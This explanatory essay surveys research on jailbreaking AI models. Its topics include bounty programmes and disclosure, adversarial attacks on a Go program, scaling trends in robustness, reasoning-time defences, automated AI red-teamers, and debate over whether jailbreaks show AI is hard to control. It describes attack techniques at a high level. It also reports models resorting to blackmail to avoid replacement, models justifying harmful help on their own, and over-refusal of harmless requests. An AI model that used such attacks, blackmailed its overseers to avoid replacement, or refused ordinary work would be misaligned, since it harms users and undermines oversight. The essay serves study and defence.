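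OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. It's unclear whether participants may warn another company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. The companies grade the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see.

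After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a separate programme for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference between Anthropic's two programmes reflects outside pressure more than the severity of the risk.

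They want all developers to accept reports year-round, publish their grading criteria and let researchers warn governments and other companies. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, alert every affected developer at once and publish how long each took to fix the problem. The clearinghouse would be modelled on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but developers don't have to respond to the reports.

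Companies also have legal reasons to avoid hearing about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a record of known risks could help someone who later sues a developer for negligence. A ban on models with any known bypass would give companies even more reason to avoid reports, because a single one could force a product off the market. Rules that required companies to acknowledge reports and publish repair times would make it harder to benefit from staying silent. Those rules would also give regulators some of the evidence needed to apply a cost standard, including how long a jailbreak typically keeps working.

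The comparison with software is limited, though. A software company can often fix a flaw completely, so publishing the details afterward does little harm to customers who have installed the update. A jailbreak fix may block only the reported version. Timm and colleagues assumed that developers had already blocked widely shared prompts, so they adapted the underlying techniques, and hundreds of the new attacks worked on Grok and Gemini. Publishing how a jailbreak works could therefore help attackers even after a fix, and copies of open-weight models already in use may never get the fix.

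Researchers can avoid much of this danger by reporting that a jailbreak exists, how severe it is and how long it took to fix, while keeping the method private. FAR.AI did something similar with its leaderboard. It sent the developers the full report before publication, removed operational details from the public version, and offers the full report to governments and established security researchers on request.

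## Do more capable models become harder to jailbreak?

More capable models become only somewhat harder to jailbreak, unless developers also train and protect them against attack. The hope that capability will bring robustness is natural, because many jailbreaks exploit what look like stupid mistakes. The AI researcher Quintin Pope has claimed that each generation of models is more robustly aligned than the last. Gleave pointed out in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024) that more data and computation have solved other problems that had resisted a decade of research. He thought it far from obvious whether the first models able to cause large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to simple jailbreaks.

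### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, by training a second program to beat it.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The second program, called the adversary, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and first faced an early version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger opponent.

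The first adversary was trained with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick and trained a new adversary with less than 14% as much computation as KataGo. The new adversary won over 97% of games against a version that looked far enough ahead to be superhuman, and it still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

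Even amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo doesn't recognize. Like a universal jailbreak, the attack was hard to find but easy to reuse. Finding it took as much computing as one graphics chip can do in roughly 2,000 days, but human experts then learned it and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

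Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays far better than any human, whereas the language models of the time were worse than people at many tasks. An opponent in Go can choose from only a few hundred legal moves, but a chatbot has to accept any text. KataGo had also trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to win. And Go lacks the built-in conflict between accuracy and robustness that may hold back image classifiers.

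*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of training games from positions typical of the attack. The improved KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But further training of the adversary, which took 8% as much computation as the defence, brought its win rate back up to 92%. Another adversary found an unrelated blunder, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

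The second defence that Tseng and colleagues tested made attacks harder but did not stop them. They ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to beat it. The final KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but the next adversary still won 42% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

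The third defence was a new Go program built on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary, so the weakness isn't limited to one network design.

Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but the defences didn't carry over to variations that a person would counter just as easily. Finding new attacks was also slow, and over the nine rounds it took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. The adversaries in these experiments could play unlimited games against a copy that never changed. Attackers have the same advantage against a downloaded language model, but not against a company's monitored service.

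### Bigger language models

FAR.AI researchers also measured how robustness changes with size in language models (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*). They tested two families of open models, the largest over a thousand times the size of the smallest. They turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam, so that it was clear whether an attack had worked. The attacker could add a short piece of text, found by automated search, to each input.

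Increasing size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. On spam detection, the success rate fell from about 90% for the smallest model to 10% for the largest, according to Gleave, but rose over part of that range. That improvement took a thousandfold increase in size, which he called "really quite inefficient".

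Adversarial training worked much better. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones but more computation in total. They also kept most of their protection when the attacker put the added text in a slightly different place than in training, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the attacker moved the text much further.

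Howe and colleagues also tested models on refusing harmful requests. Robustness rose steadily with size in these tests, but the models had already received safety training, which the researchers think explains the trend.

### Does extra computation favour the attacker or the defender?

Attackers benefit from computation too, and Howe and colleagues found that their gains follow a fairly regular curve:

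odds of success = c × (attacker's computation)^a

The numbers c and a depend on the model and the task. If a were 0.5, an attacker who used 100 times as much computation would multiply the odds of success by 10, raising a 1% success rate to about 9%. For larger models, a is often smaller, so the attacker gains less from the same increase in computation.

In one of the paper's spam results, an attack that used a millionth of the compute of the model's original training succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used ten times as much compute as the attack, an attack of the same strength succeeded less than 10% of the time. The developer used more compute than the attacker but only has to do this training once, while the attacker has to run a new search for every email. A universal attack would remove that advantage, because the attacker could reuse it across emails.

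To see what happens as both sides spend more, Howe and colleagues estimated the computation A that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the developer has spent D on adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the relation is roughly

A ∝ D^s

with s below 1 for every size they studied. Suppose s is 0.7. If the developer spends ten times as much, the attacker's cost goes up only fivefold. To raise the attacker's cost tenfold, the developer has to spend about 27 times as much. In his 2024 talk, Gleave had described the two costs as growing in proportion, which would make s equal to 1, but the paper's later version gives attackers the advantage.

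When the same proportion of compute goes to adversarial training, a larger model takes more compute to attack. If that trend continued, attacking a big enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is a long extrapolation, since the comparison covered only one kind of defence and models with at most 12 billion weights. A company can also make attacks harder with bans and monitoring, which the formula leaves out.

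### More time to reason

OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether letting models reason for longer before they answer makes them more robust to attacks. It used o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, with no special training against the attacks.

Most of the tests had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The same usually happened when the attacker planted instructions in a web page. These tests resemble prompt injection more than jailbreaks, but longer reasoning also helped against 35 known jailbreaks.

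Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. Doubling the attempts needed is useful, but it's a small gain compared with the roughly 40-fold difference in expert time that AISI found between two models. Each average is also based on only 20 successful attacks.

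Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules were unclear. An AI attacker that could reword harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the automated grader and the model's own rules, which arguably allowed many of the answers graded as harmful. They compare the model to a judge in court, who may apply a clear law better with more time but can't close a loophole in it. Similarly, when the nurse and the poisoner ask the same question, more reasoning doesn't reveal which of them is asking.

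Reasoning also creates new weaknesses. Some attacks made the models, especially o1-mini, cut their reasoning short, though a monitor can detect unusually short reasoning. Models also sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops. At every level but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, so developers can't treat long reasoning as evidence that a model reasoned well.

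*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust if the attacker couldn't see the reasoning, but consistently made them less robust if the attacker could. One likely explanation is that harmful information can appear in the reasoning even if the final answer is a refusal. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing some, the chance that at least one step would do so would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. A company can hide the reasoning from its users, but anyone who runs an open model can read it.

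Extra reasoning seems to add to existing defences more than it replaces them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, for example through adversarial training, and that model size does not explain the difference.

### AI systems as attackers

Capable models can also write attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 open models and had them imitate human red-teamers. The researchers tested over 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. The targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

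Better attackers succeeded more often, and better targets resisted more. The gap between the two mattered most. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted a curve for each target. The middle curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It gives these predictions:

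| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |

If the attacker and target improve at the same rate, the predicted success rate stays at 31%. A model gets safer only if it improves faster than the models attackers can use, and a model that stays the same becomes easier to break as attackers get better tools. Open-weight models are particularly useful to attackers because their safety training can be removed. The best ones are only months behind the leading closed models.

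Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. The forecast treats a human expert as an attacker who scores 89.8% on a multiple-choice test, but answering such questions is a different skill from breaking models. People also carry lessons from one request to the next, which the automated attackers didn't do. People did better than an automated search in the prompt-injection tests by Nasr and colleagues. Panfilov and colleagues also found that success correlated more strongly with an attacker's scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering. They suspect that persuasion matters, though they have shown only a correlation.

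Developers can use AI attackers too. If a company has a stronger model than outsiders do, it can use that model to look for weaknesses in a product before release and train against what it finds. That could make new attacks easier to find, which was the main bottleneck in the Go experiments. Panfilov and colleagues expect automated attacks to become the main way to test future models.

### Capability, spending or better methods?

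The best-defended systems of 2026 are much harder to break than those of 2023. Their developers have more capable models and better methods, and they spend more on defence, but these changes tend to happen together. For example, Claude Fable 5 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker far better than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, but it was both more capable and more heavily protected, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

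Comparisons that hold capability fixed are more useful. Sharma and colleagues added classifiers to an otherwise unchanged Claude model, and these stopped most of the automated jailbreaks that had worked without them. Capability can't explain the improvement, since the underlying model was the same.

Panfilov and colleagues also found the reverse case. Four early Llama models, released by Meta in 2023 and 2024, resisted attack far better than their capability predicted, while later and more capable Llama models fell back to the general trend. The researchers suspect that the early models had unusually heavy safety training. Part of the robustness came with a drawback, because the Llama 2 models are known for refusing harmless requests.

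Differences between companies also suggest that capability alone doesn't determine how hard a model is to jailbreak. All four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard were among the most capable of mid-2026, but the estimated price of a universal jailbreak varied more than 200-fold. Grok 4.5 was also more resistant to jailbreaks than Grok 4.3 only in the biological domain, whereas a general gain in capability should have helped in all five domains.

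Most of the recent improvement should therefore be credited to work on defence, not to capability itself. It's harder to tell how much came from spending and how much from better methods. Methods clearly matter, since Anthropic's newer classifier system needs far less computation than the old one and appears at least as hard to break. Such advances made strong protection affordable. But Grok and Gemini were still easy to jailbreak in July 2026, even though Anthropic had publicly described its first classifiers in early 2025. Differences in effort probably explain why only some companies have strong protection, since a company also has to pay for red-teaming, retraining and monitoring, and accept some over-refusal.

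Capability does contribute indirectly to jailbreak resistance. Anthropic's classifiers are language models trained on examples that other language models wrote, and much weaker models could not have done this work as well. But Google and SpaceXAI also have models that could do it, so a lack of capable models doesn't explain why their safeguards were weaker.

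## Do jailbreaks show that AI systems are hard to control?

Jailbreaks are only weak evidence that AI systems are hard to control. They prove that developers haven't made models behave as intended on every input, but optimists and pessimists about AI risk can both explain that. Optimists expect developers to get even very advanced AI systems to do what they intend without great difficulty, while pessimists expect developers to fail unless someone finds much better methods. The two sides have argued about jailbreaks since at least 2023, partly because they mean different things by control.

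### Who controls a jailbroken model?

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that a jailbroken model is still under someone's control, though no longer the developer's. The developer trains the model to refuse something, a user finds a way to get it anyway, and the developer trains the model again. At each stage the model does what the last person to act on it wanted. Pope compared this to a ping-pong match, where the ball changes direction because the players hit it, not because it naturally tends to turn round.

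Nora Belrose and Pope made a similar argument later that year in *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They wrote that jailbreaks "are themselves an AI control method", so it makes no sense to cite them as evidence that AI is hard to control. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He argued that the developer wanted a model that would never say racist things, whatever anyone typed, yet a little pressure from a user was enough to make it say them. Marks agreed that the user had controlled the model, but thought this meant that the developer had failed to control it.

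Both descriptions are accurate. Pope and Belrose would call an AI system uncontrollable if nobody could steer it. Marks asks whether the developer can make it follow a rule while other people try to make it break that rule. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance". A model that complies only until someone pressures it doesn't meet that definition. Marks's definition is the right one for misuse, because a chatbot that helps a terrorist is dangerous even though someone is steering it.

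Pope's account also implies that if a model obeys whoever acted on it last, users should nearly always get their way, because they write their prompts after the developer has finished training. That was roughly true of the leading models of early 2023, when at least one of 28 attacks worked on every harmful request that Wei and colleagues tried. It isn't true of the best-defended systems of 2026. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. One reason is that a classifier can check the model's answer after the user has written the prompt, so the developer acts last. This undermines the ping-pong comparison but supports Pope's wider case, because it shows that a developer's wishes can prevail over a determined user's.

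Pope also saw a great advantage in people's complete control over an AI system's inputs, which they never have over another person's. Developers have that control in the laboratory but give up much of it when they release a chatbot, because strangers then write most of the model's input. Whoever writes the prompt then has the advantage, and in a prompt injection that person is neither the developer nor the user.

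Another commenter on Byrnes's post defended Belrose and Pope by pointing out that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, which makes it a case of misuse and little evidence about whether AI systems will pursue aims of their own. That is a good reply to anyone who treats a jailbreak as a minor act of rebellion by the AI. A model that gives a user forbidden instructions is doing what the user asked, and doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal of its own.

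But a refusal can also fail when nobody has tried to get round it. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after harmless training in mathematics or programming, some reasoning models fulfilled harmful requests because they had generated their own justifications, for example by assuming that the user had a good reason. A person still sent the request, but the developer's training had caused the model to justify fulfilling it. This is a failure of control even by Pope's definition, because neither the user nor the developer was trying to weaken the refusals.

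AI could still be dangerous even if it were easy to control. Byrnes assumes that the technical problem has an easy solution and still expects AI systems to take over eventually. He argues that some people would deliberately build systems strongly driven toward some goal, whether to make money, win a war or see what happens. Pope instead fears that controllable AI will let governments and rich companies buy unlimited loyal intelligence and concentrate power to an extreme degree.

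### Protection against accidents

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar argue that safety training's main achievement is to protect ordinary users from accidents, and that people alarmed by jailbreaks misunderstand its purpose. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could already write homework essays, but it might also respond to an innocent phrase with an offensive stereotype. Meta released Galactica a couple of weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Safety training largely solved this problem, which made it possible to sell chatbots to the public. Users can still get offensive text out of a chatbot, but they now have to try.

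Narayanan and colleagues argue that safety training was never a workable defence against skilled attackers, so it doesn't matter that such attackers can defeat it. A government can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to remove the safety training from an open-weight model. Society has to prepare for models without safeguards anyway, and should protect what attackers will target, such as social media and software. In a March 2024 follow-up, *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

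The part about open-weight models has become more true since then. According to The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), removing a model's guardrails used to be complicated but now takes very little effort. The chief executive of one AI security company told the newspaper that "you can just do it from your phone".

The argument is weaker for the most capable models. It assumes that an attacker who can't jailbreak a closed model has another model that is just as useful. That may be false for some months after a major release, as Anthropic judged it was for Fable 5's knowledge of biology. During such a period, the developer's safeguards are the main obstacle to an attacker who wants the new capability. Narayanan and colleagues also leave out of their argument filters that use a separate model, which account for much of the progress since 2023. *AI safety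 is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the follow-up, sensibly argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children.

How alarming a jailbreak is depends on what the model can do. Narayanan and colleagues compare a plain chatbot to a social media site, where moderators miss many harmful posts, but a single miss rarely does much damage and the company can find and ban the offender later. When a model can read someone's email or act on their behalf, Narayanan and colleagues think software security is the better comparison, because one failure could cause irreversible damage. They expected the social media comparison to fit less well as AI systems gained autonomy. Many models now work as agents, so the group's relaxed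 view of jailbreaks covers a smaller share of AI use than it did when they wrote.

In a footnote, Narayanan and colleagues extend the argument to AI systems that might seek power for themselves. They see no reason to think such a system would ever be more capable than people who misuse AI. If safety training can't stop those people, they argue, it doesn't matter whether it would stop a rogue AI, since society needs other defences anyway. This overlooks the fact that a company may have given its own AI agents access to computers that a criminal would have to break into. Defences against outsiders won't necessarily stop a system that already has access.

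Safety training could also work well at keeping a model from going rogue, even if it often fails to stop criminals from misusing it. It may give a model good intentions that hold as long as nobody tries to subvert them, just as it prevents accidental insults. Its failure against attackers is therefore poor evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it, and pessimists need a further argument to show that the training would fail then too.

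### Did the models learn the rule?

Jeremy Andreoletti makes such an argument in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026). Inner misalignment means that a model trained to behave well has learned some other objective, which produces the same behaviour in training but not when conditions change. Many arguments that AI could cause human extinction depend on inner misalignment. The opposing view, alignment by default, is that human values are so common in the text models learn from that a capable model will pick them up easily.

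Andreoletti treats jailbreaks as a test of the two views. He considers only requests that are plainly wrong, such as one for nerve-agent instructions, and argues as follows:

- The rule against helping people cause obvious serious harm is simple, and human writing is full of it.
- The model knows that such requests are wrong, apparently even while it is answering them.
- The people who grade answers never reward a harmful one, so the training points the right way.
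- Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem, and have tried for years.

Andreoletti writes, "If alignment by default works anywhere, it should work here." Yet models that refuse a request in its usual form will answer the same request when it is put in an unfamiliar form. He concludes that the models learned narrow substitutes for the rule, and that these give the right answer only on inputs like those in training.

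He is right that models haven't learned to apply the rule everywhere. Ifebi and colleagues showed the same thing by testing requests that kept the same meaning across languages. Experiments also support his claim that models know better, at least in small open models, where researchers found signs that a model had recognised a request as harmful and answered it anyway.

It's less clear that the training pushes in only one direction. Developers also reward models for following instructions and penalise them for straying from their original probabilities, and both aims can conflict with the rule against harm. A rival objective should also be hard to remove, but Qi and colleagues greatly reduced one weakness to jailbreaks with a small amount of retraining. That makes the weakness look more like the result of poor training than of a different goal, though the retrained model still failed against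 some attacks.

Much also depends on how broadly one defines "objective". In the arguments about extinction, a misaligned system pursues a goal across many situations and makes plans to achieve it. A model that refuses harmful requests inconsistently has learned something other than what its developer intended, which fits Andreoletti's definition, but it isn't necessarily planning anything. Jailbreaks are good evidence of inconsistent refusal but poor evidence of a hidden plan, because the user chooses the harm that a jailbroken model does.

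Readers of the post raised other objections. One compared a jailbroken model to the hero of *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him it's a simulation. The boy has a conscience but acts on false information. Another reader thought that many jailbreaks work this way, by describing circumstances in which helping would be right. The model treats an absurd story as true, and its decision would be reasonable if it were. This reader took such jailbreaks as a sign that models have learned a moral system, because appealing to special circumstances would otherwise be pointless.

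Deception may explain some jailbreaks, but it can't explain all of them. Translating a request into Swahili adds no false information. Some automated attacks add text that looks meaningless to people, so it's hard to see what false belief they could create. The commenters disagreed about how common each kind is, and one suggested counting examples in collections of real jailbreaks to settle it. Even where deception is the explanation, it only partly excuses the model, because a model with good values is still not secure if it is easily deceived.

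The same reader objected that a language model can write as many different characters. Some jailbreaks replace the helpful assistant with a character that has no scruples, so the assistant might be well-intentioned but no longer be the one answering. On this view, alignment is a property of individual characters, and it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is aligned.

Andreoletti accepted that it makes more sense to speak of a character's alignment than a model's, but replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. Alignment by default then requires that developers can easily train a good character and easily keep the model acting as that character. He thinks jailbreaks are strong evidence that the model is hard to keep in character, but only weak evidence that a good character is hard to train. Lu and colleagues' results fit this fairly well, because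 holding a model close to its usual character stopped many persona jailbreaks but far from all of them.

The objection about characters is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model's harmful characters can emerge without a jailbreak or even an attacker. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the AI researcher Owain Evans described training a model on innocuous personal details, such as someone's favourite soup or composer. The model inferred that the details were Adolf Hitler's and began to identify as him. Even a thorough safety audit would have passed the training data. Lu and colleagues also saw models drift away from the assistant character in ordinary conversations that resembled therapy.

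A third objection is that jailbreaks show that alignment is imperfect, which is a much weaker claim than that models are misaligned. People wouldn't usually call someone wicked because a clever enough trickster could get them to do something wrong. A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* makes a related point about the definition of "aligned". For any language model, one can apparently find, with enough computation, an input that makes it produce almost any text. If "aligned" meant that no input could cause bad behaviour, no language model would qualify, and the word could not be used to distinguish good models from bad ones.

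Marks's complaint avoids this trap because he relied on how little pressure it took to find a bad input, not on the mere existence of one. The pressure required has since changed. Some leading models still take little to jailbreak, but it now takes a great deal to get the best-defended ones to help with a weapon. His complaint therefore applies more to the model alone than to the complete system. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers stopped far more attacks than safety training did. Developers have largely succeeded in building good defences around models, but have had less success in getting the model itself to follow a rule.

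### Being right almost every time

Researchers have long asked whether image classifiers learn the intended rule or a rough copy of it. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis (2024) uses the history of these classifiers to ask how worried people should be about AI in general. Adversarial examples suggest that even a classifier that identifies nearly every photograph of a bird has learned a category with an irregular boundary, which excludes some obvious birds and includes many things that are obviously not birds.

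Davis describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that shows how a network can be right almost every time without having learned the rule. They trained a network to classify points by which of two spheres they were on. The spheres had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million new points. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that was wrong along most of its axes, so parts of each sphere lay on the wrong side of it.

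Some arithmetic makes this less mysterious. Suppose a classifier calculates

score = a₁x₁² + a₂x₂² + … + aₙxₙ²

and puts a point on the inner sphere if the score is below 1. The simplest correct solution gives every a the same value, for example 0.8. The inner sphere then always scores 0.8 and the outer one 1.3² × 0.8, or about 1.35. Now suppose training has set half of the values to 1.2 and the other half to 0.4. Every one of them is wrong, because an inner point lying exactly along an axis with a = 1.2 scores 1.2, and an outer point along an axis with a = 0.4 scores only 0.68. But a random point spreads its length over all the axes, so the errors average out to almost exactly 0.8 and 1.35. In 500 dimensions, this classifier would make a mistake on fewer than one random point in a trillion. An attacker who knew the values could produce a mistake immediately.

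Ordinary tests of a language model are like the random points. A model might pass millions of them with a rule that is wrong in many directions, and the fault would not show in its everyday behaviour.

Researchers disagreed about this long before ChatGPT. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicted that networks trained by today's methods would keep what he called "weird squiggles", inputs that make them behave in ways their developers didn't intend. He thought no physically possible amount of extra computing power could remove them on its own. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data, though classifying every altered picture correctly would take a larger network than classifying most of them.

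Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano, largely because of an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. They adversarially trained image classifiers, then altered pictures to fool the classifiers. The alterations were at most about 23% as large as the typical difference between two photographs, but they also changed what people thought the pictures showed after a brief look. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The trained networks therefore seem to rely on some of the same patterns as human vision, as one would hope if the squiggles can be removed.

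Later results haven't settled the question. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has hardly improved since Davis wrote. Bartoldson and colleagues found that larger networks and more data help, as Christiano expected, but they estimated that matching human performance on its small images would take about 10^30 operations. That is impractical today, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that no physically possible amount of computation would be enough, and better methods could lower the estimate. One reader of Davis's essay doubted that adversarial training could solve the problem, because it seems to suppress particular bad features without fixing the cause. Adversarial training also requires someone to specify the expected attacks and the right answers, and nobody can do either completely for text.

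A jailbroken language model often does represent the request as harmful, whereas the classifier that mistakes a truck for an ostrich shows no sign of representing the truck. This difference is encouraging because the language model may have learned the concept of harm fairly well without learning to act on it. Davis notes that having the right concept is necessary for doing the right thing but may not be enough. Jailbreaks illustrate this gap, and they shift the concern from whether AI systems will understand human values to whether they will reliably act on that understanding.

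### Jailbreaks as an early warning

MIRI, which campaigns for a halt to the race to build superhuman AI, cites jailbreaks as one of several early signs that AI is very difficult to control. In the short memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, it writes that "with just a few words" anyone can get any AI to date to behave radically differently from how its developer intended, and that people often discover these jailbreaks within hours of a model's release.

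The claim that every model can be broken agrees with AISI's record. "Within hours" is also literally true of one well-defended model, which took AISI's specialists seven hours to break. For Grok 4.5, the phrase may even overstate the time needed, since 77% of the attacks that FAR.AI's expert chose were universal jailbreaks.

The phrase "with just a few words" is misleading for the best-defended systems, which are protected by the time it takes to find a jailbreak, however short the jailbreak is. Red-teamers needed an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak of Anthropic's two-classifier design, and a bounty programme for Fable 5's computer-security safeguards found none in about 1,000 hours. The resulting behaviour also isn't always radically different from what the developer intended. The jailbreak that led the US government to suspend Fable 5 got the model to point out software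 flaws that weaker models could also find.

The memo is more accurate about how developers respond. According to MIRI, developers can only patch individual problems by trial and error, because they don't understand what goes on inside their models well enough to fix the cause. That describes much of the work on jailbreaks quite well. But enough trial and error can still produce a strong defence, as the growing difficulty of attacks shows. Davies attributes the improvement to effort and investment. He recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand the situation and refuse, and he had seen no evidence of this.

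MIRI's better evidence comes from cases where nobody jailbroke the model. In July 2025, xAI instructed its model Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well, and it began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI's own instruction had helped produce this behaviour, so no attacker had to overcome xAI's wishes. Pope's comparison doesn't fit this case, because xAI was the last player to hit the ball and the ball went somewhere xAI didn't want.

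MIRI also cites experiments in which models from every major developer sometimes resorted to blackmail when that was the only way to achieve their goal or avoid being replaced. These results are harder to interpret because researchers designed the situations to elicit such behavior. But the experiments test whether a model will misbehave without being asked to, which jailbreaks don't. Such cases are therefore better evidence about whether AI systems will turn against their developers than any number of jailbreaks.

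### How far should jailbreaks change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the strength of the evidence. Call alignment "hard" if the pessimists are right and "easy" if the optimists are. Then

new odds of hard to easy = old odds × P(jailbreaks persist if hard) / P(jailbreaks persist if easy)

Suppose jailbreaks had a 95% chance of persisting until now if alignment is hard, and a 70% chance if it is easy. The second figure is high because attackers can try any text, companies want useful models, and some companies spend little on defence. None of that depends on alignment being hard. The ratio of the two figures is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, and it changes people's views as follows:

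| Probability of "hard" before | Probability of "hard" after |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 92% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the argument has persuaded so few people. Someone with no view becomes slightly more pessimistic, and people who already had a view hardly change it.

After the first few jailbreaks, new ones add very little evidence that AI systems are hard to control. Ten independent pieces of evidence of this strength would raise a probability from 50% to over 95%, but ten jailbreaks are not independent. Once people know that attackers broke last year's models, both optimists and pessimists expect someone to break this year's, so a pessimist who counts each jailbreak separately is counting the same fact repeatedly.

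The disagreement is mainly over the 70%. Andreoletti in effect argues that it should be much lower, because a capable model should learn a simple, heavily trained rule if alignment is easy. At 20%, an even chance would rise to 83%. The 20% figure would be fair for the people Davies remembers, who expected smarter models to stop falling for jailbreaks, and they should change their minds accordingly. It would be less fair to Pope, whose claim that each generation of models is more robustly aligned than the last is compatible with all of them being breakable. On the other side, Yudkowsky deserves some credit for describing in 2018 the kind of failure that later appeared. Predictions made in advance are the best guide here, because almost any view can be made to fit almost any result afterward.

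On the same figures, the probability that jailbreaks would have disappeared was 5% if alignment is hard and 30% if it is easy, so their disappearance would have raised an even chance of "easy" to 86%. Anyone who treats persistent jailbreaks as evidence that alignment is hard therefore has to treat their disappearance as evidence that it is easy. Andreoletti accepts this only in part, writing that an end to jailbreaks would be weak evidence because solving a problem after years of trial and error is different from finding it easy. That's reasonable if "easy" means getting alignment right without much effort. But then years of jailbreaks are evidence only against that strong claim, not against the more modest view that developers will succeed if they keep working.

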